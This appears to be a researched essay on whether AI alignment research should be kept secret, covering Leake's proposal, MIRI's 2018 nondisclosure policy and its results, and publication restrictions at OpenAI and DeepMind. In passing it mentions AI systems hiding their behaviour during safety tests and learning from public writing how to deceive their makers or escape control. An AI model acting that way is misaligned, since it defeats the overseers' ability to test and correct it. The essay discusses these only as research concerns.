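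In that 2022 post, Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 1% chance to 2% adds about one bit, while going from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06. The measure gives pessimists like Yudkowsky, who joked about doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", a reason to keep trying when success looks almost impossible.

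A commenter told Daniel that Yudkowsky's own words contradicted him, since Yudkowsky defines dignity as whatever improves the odds of survival, however admirable or shameful it looks. But the commenter agreed with Daniel that more caution about publishing was a bad idea, because they thought it would make survival less likely. Leake thinks it would make survival more likely. Both sides could call their position dignified because the definition leaves open whether silence helps.

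### Could the work go on in private?

Some commenters tried to design the private channels that Leake's proposal lacked. One suggested adding a type of forum post called "marked", a deliberately dull name because a word like "secret" would attract attention. Members in good standing would see the title and summary, but would have to declare that they were going to read the post before seeing the rest. The author, the administrators and other members could see who had read it. If someone opened an unusual number of these posts, the forum could freeze their access and alert people who had read the same ones. Existing members would vouch for new ones, and the forum would also check for anyone vouching too freely.

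Another commenter pointed out that a leaker could take screenshots. Tracking would catch a spy who copied hundreds of documents, but an idea as important as the transformer would fit in one post.

A different commenter offered to build an encrypted forum, much like the platform Leake had once wished for. Each user would publish a key that others could use to encrypt posts for them, and keep a private key for reading those posts. Authors would choose their readers, and the server would store only encrypted text. Someone replied that everyone they knew who used encryption on the chat service Element had lost their keys. Better software could fix that problem, but encryption can't stop a chosen reader from passing on what they read.

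LawrenceC suggested that small, stable groups of researchers who trust one another, such as a research organisation, share work internally, consider its side effects, and then release it in stages to wider audiences. This is the most realistic of the proposals because many people at alignment organisations already work this way. But Beren expects trusted groups to be swamped with requests to judge ideas, and thinks they will produce only a minority of the insights that alignment needs. He adds that people who can't tell colleagues what they are working on become isolated and lose chances for feedback. Researchers outside the groups lose more. *Consider keeping your threat models private* suggests privately sharing new accounts of how AI might do harm, to keep them out of training data, but concedes that this would make useful work harder for researchers outside the major organisations.

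One commenter thought no private community could succeed. If it were large enough to compete with AI companies, they would notice it and send spies, and if it were split into cells small enough to keep spies out, it would be too lifeless to solve alignment. The commenter later called this too absolute and suggested tracking readers. Another LessWrong user worried that national intelligence agencies could probably get into any site alignment researchers built, so the secrets would reach only the most capable and dangerous organisations.

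These objections are not decisive, because by Leake's own reasoning each extra person who pays attention to an idea does a little more harm, so a leak wouldn't ruin everything. A private forum with a few spies in it would still have far fewer readers than a public one. But its members would certainly lose outside criticism, and the benefit of secrecy would depend on how dangerous their ideas really are.

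Private sharing also requires people to keep secrets they think are silly. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI Risk* proposed in 2023 that if another alignment researcher tells you something they consider dangerous, you should not pass it on, even if you find it trivial or absurd. Researchers disagree about where the danger lies, and the view closest to the truth probably looks unconvincing to most of them. If they all leaked whatever seemed harmless to them, either the truly dangerous ideas would get out or people would stop talking to anyone who disagreed with them.

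The rule exempts people who already knew the information or later discover it themselves. Without this exemption, a stranger could forbid you to mention birds by saying that birds are dangerous. One reader thought the rule would also let Bob stop people discussing Alice's research because he was worried about it. Leake explained that if Alice told you about it, only her opinion counts, and the rule's author confirmed this.

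The exception means that telling someone a secret shouldn't make them more likely to spread it, so people become safer to confide in. But the author admits that hearing an idea may lead someone to rediscover it, and that they may then wrongly believe they would have found it anyway. The rule also worsens the problem Beren described, because someone who hears a bad idea under it can't publicly explain why the idea is bad.

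Leake answers arguments like Beren's by saying that solving alignment is more like a single engineering project than a field of research. People working on a project need only the facts useful to it, rather than everything that researchers in a field would try to learn about the subject. Small groups and individuals complete large projects, such as compilers and game engines. Leake thinks the alignment project must be at least partly private because some of the important insights will also help capabilities.

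The comparison fits some kinds of alignment research better than others. Someone building a compiler can test it by running programs through it, and can draw on decades of public computer science. Nobody can test a superintelligence's goals so easily, and researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like. A plan like Orthogonal's, with definite mathematical steps, is closer to an engineering project, but people still have to find out whether those steps are right. Criticism from strangers probably helps more with that than with building a game engine.

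### A demand for more openness

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls for alignment research to become far more open, with "full transparency of methods" and systematic attempts to break results. While ordinary AI researchers need to show that a system can do something, safety researchers need to show that it won't, even when people try to provoke it or when the system hides its behaviour during tests. The best evidence for such a claim is that hostile outsiders have tried to refute it and failed, and they need access to the work to try.

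In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Only one met the study's standard for transparency, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. This is a problem for Leake's critics because it suggests that publishing doesn't bring much of the scrutiny they value. But Navaie coded the papers alone, and a paper can't cite a replication done after it appears. The study also wouldn't have counted informal criticism from a forum post's readers.

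Even Navaie doesn't want researchers to release everything. They could choose between four levels of disclosure:

- full public release;
- public release with dangerous details removed;
- access for vetted outsiders who agree to handle the material responsibly;
- delayed release, with an immediate public notice that the material exists and why it is restricted.

To withhold anything, researchers would need approval from a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert. The committee would have to describe who might misuse the material and how much harm they could do, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. It would publish a signed record of the decision, which others could challenge. Early conceptual work would face much lighter requirements than claims that a system is safe to deploy.

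This reverses Leake's default by requiring authors to justify silence instead of publication. It also answers Beren's complaint that nobody can challenge a claim of danger. Leake's objection to warning labels would presumably apply to the public record too. The committees would also have trouble with the small, indirect help to capabilities that Leake worries about, because it rarely involves an identifiable person misusing a particular result.

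Navaie hopes to separate evidence that a system is safe from knowledge of how to build it, much as drug companies publish trial results but not how they make the drug. That should work well for safety tests, because researchers can often describe the results without revealing the most dangerous prompts. It will be harder for interpretability, because an explanation of how a model works is both the evidence that outsiders need to check and the insight that Leake wants to keep from OpenAI.

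## Other cases of withholding AI research since 2018

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI had applied much of what Leake proposes to its own research more than five years earlier. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

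The policy covered most of MIRI's work, especially a programme it had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for a new basis for AI that people could understand and direct from the start. This would be an alternative to training neural networks by gradient descent (many small automatic corrections). They built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI disclosed little else about the programme, though it continued to publish some of its agent foundations research.

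Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Infinity confused even the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student can now think about it clearly because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. Soares wanted the same for ideas such as "optimization", but he worried that nobody could predict how else clearer concepts might be used.

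Soares described two ways MIRI's insights could turn out. They could be like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, making calculations more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Or they could be like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't by itself tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Insights of that kind might help advance AI capabilities five or ten years later in ways nobody foresaw, so Soares wanted to be able to delay publication for a long time.

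Soares made a more cautious version of Leake's claim that alignment research spills over into capabilities. He thought it plausible that MIRI's work would do so, whereas Leake thinks nearly all such work does. He also thought the danger depended on how soon powerful AI would arrive, which Leake denies. If deep learning was about to reach human-level AI, MIRI's abstract ideas would have little time to influence anyone's capabilities research. Soares kept the policy because his colleagues disagreed about timelines and he didn't want to rely on short ones. By his reasoning, the case for withholding theoretical work gets weaker as powerful AI gets nearer, but the case for withholding interpretability research doesn't, since a company could immediately try out a finding on its current models.

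Several of Soares's reasons for withholding MIRI's research were unrelated to danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he doubted that many people would benefit. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was still at the stage of Faraday's notes. He also found that people underestimate how much attention they give to how their work will look to others.

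Of MIRI's reasons for secrecy, the most relevant to the dispute under Leake's essay is psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that an insight might help advance AI capabilities, so they flinched away from having insights at all, and Soares feared that they were avoiding most of the ideas they needed. The researchers reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, since they could have an idea first and worry about it afterwards.

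Leake's critics predicted that secrecy would make people afraid to think, the opposite of what MIRI's researchers reported. Both effects could be real, because MIRI's researchers had colleagues to talk to, while a lone researcher who followed Leake's advice might have nobody. The MIRI researchers who reported the benefit were also already anxious about advancing AI capabilities. Secrecy relieved that anxiety, and a researcher who had never felt it would have gained much less.

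Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, work with people elsewhere and raise money, and that keeping secrets would itself take effort. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but expected MIRI to face most of the other drawbacks in full. He still expected research to go faster overall. But he said he was describing his own thinking, not making an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position. MIRI also had its own money and staff, which many of the people Leake addresses lack.

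Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction its reporters had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful for one organisation to take the step, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less. A reader planning a dissertation on AI with limited aims sympathised with MIRI, but said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what its staff already knew.

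### What became of MIRI's secret research

The policy soon made MIRI harder to assess, even for its own staff. Scott Garrabrant, who led its agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of five categories in 2018. The published work matched his predictions in two categories and fell short in three. In its review of that year, MIRI warned against reading much into these results, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

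Money was less of a problem than Soares had feared, at least at first. MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and just over $7.4 million in 2020, although part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020. Large funders, unlike members of the public, can presumably ask about unpublished work before giving. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader said that withholding most of its work might be reasonable when MIRI approached large private donors, but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy had less to do with the missing information than the reader supposed, and that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively.

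The research itself disappointed MIRI. It had described the new programme's progress in 2018 as "steady and significant", though slower than it wanted. In December 2019 it still saw steady progress, but few concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing mainly on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme.

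A MIRI employee commenting on the fundraiser said more bluntly that a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The same employee called the agent foundations work, much of which MIRI had published, a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

MIRI's open and secret research can't be compared fairly, because MIRI kept back the more speculative programme, which was more likely to fail in any case, and the open work on agent foundations had a head start of several years. Nobody knows how the secret programme would have gone in public. If the theory was wrong, an outside critic might have found the flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years, but if the problem was simply too hard, criticism would have made little difference and explaining the work to outsiders would have taken time. Soares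 didn't list secrecy among the possible causes of the failure, but he had no way of ruling it out.

The benefits are just as hard to measure, so Clark got some data on the side effects of secrecy but hardly any on whether it helps. Secrecy was worthwhile only if the research would have helped capabilities more than alignment, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing it. MIRI was trying to replace gradient descent while companies were getting excellent results from it, and Soares had guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work. The companies would therefore probably have ignored it, in which case secrecy prevented little harm. Its clearest lasting drawback is then that other researchers can't learn from the failure. Anyone who now has a similar idea may spend years finding out what MIRI's staff could tell them.

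MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of research, according to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organization's aim as an agreement between governments to halt the most advanced AI development "for a very long time". Bourgon gave no sign that nondisclosure had caused the change, but the new strategy depends on public persuasion, which Leake encourages.

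Conjecture, whose three levels of secrecy Orthogonal took as a precedent, worried more about leaks than MIRI did in its announcement. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) points out that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is 21%. The policy therefore hides secret projects from most of the staff, and lets anyone at Conjecture start a project as secret unless the chief executive can justify refusing. Conjecture hoped that others would adopt similar rules, but later said that no other organisation had publicly committed to doing so.

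### Publication review at the AI companies

The largest AI companies also withhold research, mostly for commercial reasons. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish and post online in about 2022, when they were turning their research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there had still been room for research with no obvious commercial use, but suspected that such research had since become harder to protect.

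A former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer not to name him, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. He said this also affected which projects people took on, since few wanted to spend months on work they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

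Secrecy seems to have had opposite effects at MIRI and OpenAI. MIRI's staff felt free to explore dangerous ideas because nobody expected them to publish, while OpenAI's staff wanted to publish and avoided subjects that might not get through review. A safety researcher who mainly wants to warn the public has little reason to do work that only colleagues will read.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and refused to release others, particularly if they contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. According to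 Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by its own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, complained that DeepMind's rules would slow innovation. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* likewise describes companies keeping research private, which slowed the exchange of ideas that had helped AI to advance. Leake might welcome some of this secrecy. By Leake's test, a company that hides a better training method from its rivals benefits everyone, even if it only wants to beat them.

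But commercial review doesn't sort papers by their effects on alignment and capabilities. A paper showing that a model fails in some unexpected way may be very useful to safety researchers and of little use to anyone building a stronger model, but reviewers who worry about the company's image will hold it back because it is embarrassing. The same reviewers may approve an impressive capabilities result that doesn't give away too much. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company withheld a paper because it was dangerous or because it was unflattering. If more people accepted Leake's argument, companies would have a respectable excuse to withhold either kind of paper.

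At least one company, Anthropic, has described a rule much closer to Leake's, which resembles the milder position Leake took in the comments. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public* quoted Anthropic as saying that it considers no area of research safe to publish without question. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities in each case, and has a formal review for difficult ones. Anthropic also sells AI models, so its reviewers have a commercial interest in some of its decisions.

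By late 2026 the dispute at DeepMind had spread from papers to what staff could say. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described growing frustration in the company's London office over legally binding limits on employees' speech. Staff objected especially to contracts that ban criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it doesn't apply the ban to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new employees, but researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. Such bans affect research because scientists who aren't allowed to criticise their employer can't easily tell the public that it is withholding a worrying result.

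### Alignment findings that stay inside

Companies may also be withholding solutions. In *Notes*, safety researcher Daniel Tan (2026) suggested in May that they probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish, because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. He was referring to post-training, the later stages of training, such as RLHF. Companies use these stages both to shape a model's character and to make it better at its job, so an honest account of how they shape character would also reveal how they improve performance. Tan thought this might explain why a recent Anthropic post on how it shapes the motivations of its Claude models contained so little detail.

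This is a guess, and the missing detail is weak evidence for it, since a company may publish a short post because it has little to report. But the guess fits the view, held by Leake and many of Leake's critics, that much alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research. If they are right, companies that guard their training methods will also guard alignment findings.

The result is nearly the reverse of what Leake wants, because the knowledge stays with the companies building more powerful AI and doesn't reach safety researchers elsewhere. A company's safety staff can use its unpublished research, which is a benefit if that company is the one that builds superintelligence. But independent researchers can't check whether the methods work, and may be trying to solve problems that somebody has already solved.

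In the earlier example, a finding saves alignment researchers two months and capabilities researchers three. Leake's advice to keep quiet makes sense for an outsider who makes this discovery, but if the leading company makes it, the company already has its three months, whether or not it publishes. Publication would give outside alignment researchers their two months, and would bring superintelligence closer only if it let a rival overtake the leader or frightened the leader into hurrying. Even by Leake's test, a leading company can therefore have a stronger reason than an outsider to publish the same alignment finding, though it also has a stronger commercial reason not to.

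Outside researchers depend on such findings. In an earlier note, from November 2025, Tan described AI companies as rushing towards general AI with a limited budget for safety, and thought outsiders could best help by showing which problems matter or by developing methods that companies can easily adopt. Both are harder for people who don't know what the companies have already tried. Both also require outsiders to publish, or at least to show their methods to the companies that Leake wants to withhold research from.

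### Newer reasons for keeping quiet

Some people now want to withhold writing about AI because of what models might learn from it. Companies train their models on public text, which includes years of discussion of how an AI might deceive its makers or escape their control. A model could learn a useful plan from such writing, or learn that people expect an AI to deceive. This worry prompted the proposal, mentioned earlier, to share only in private any new accounts of how AI might do harm. It applies even to papers that would teach capabilities researchers nothing, so Leake's comparison of the two fields would not cover it. It also calls for a milder remedy, since developers could leave such texts out of their training data while people went on reading them. That would depend on developers cooperating, and copies and summaries would be hard to filter out.

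Mathematicians have begun to see a different reason for secrecy. In a post that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted in September, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it" before the original project has time to reach its full potential. Tao feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions, reversing centuries of open science and doing lasting damage to the field.

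Tao regards this secrecy as a loss, but his explanation of it supports Leake's claim that drawing attention to an idea can matter as much as revealing it. Drawing attention probably has the strongest effect where a computer can check the answer, so a rumour about faster training is likely to attract far more automated effort than one about alignment theory.
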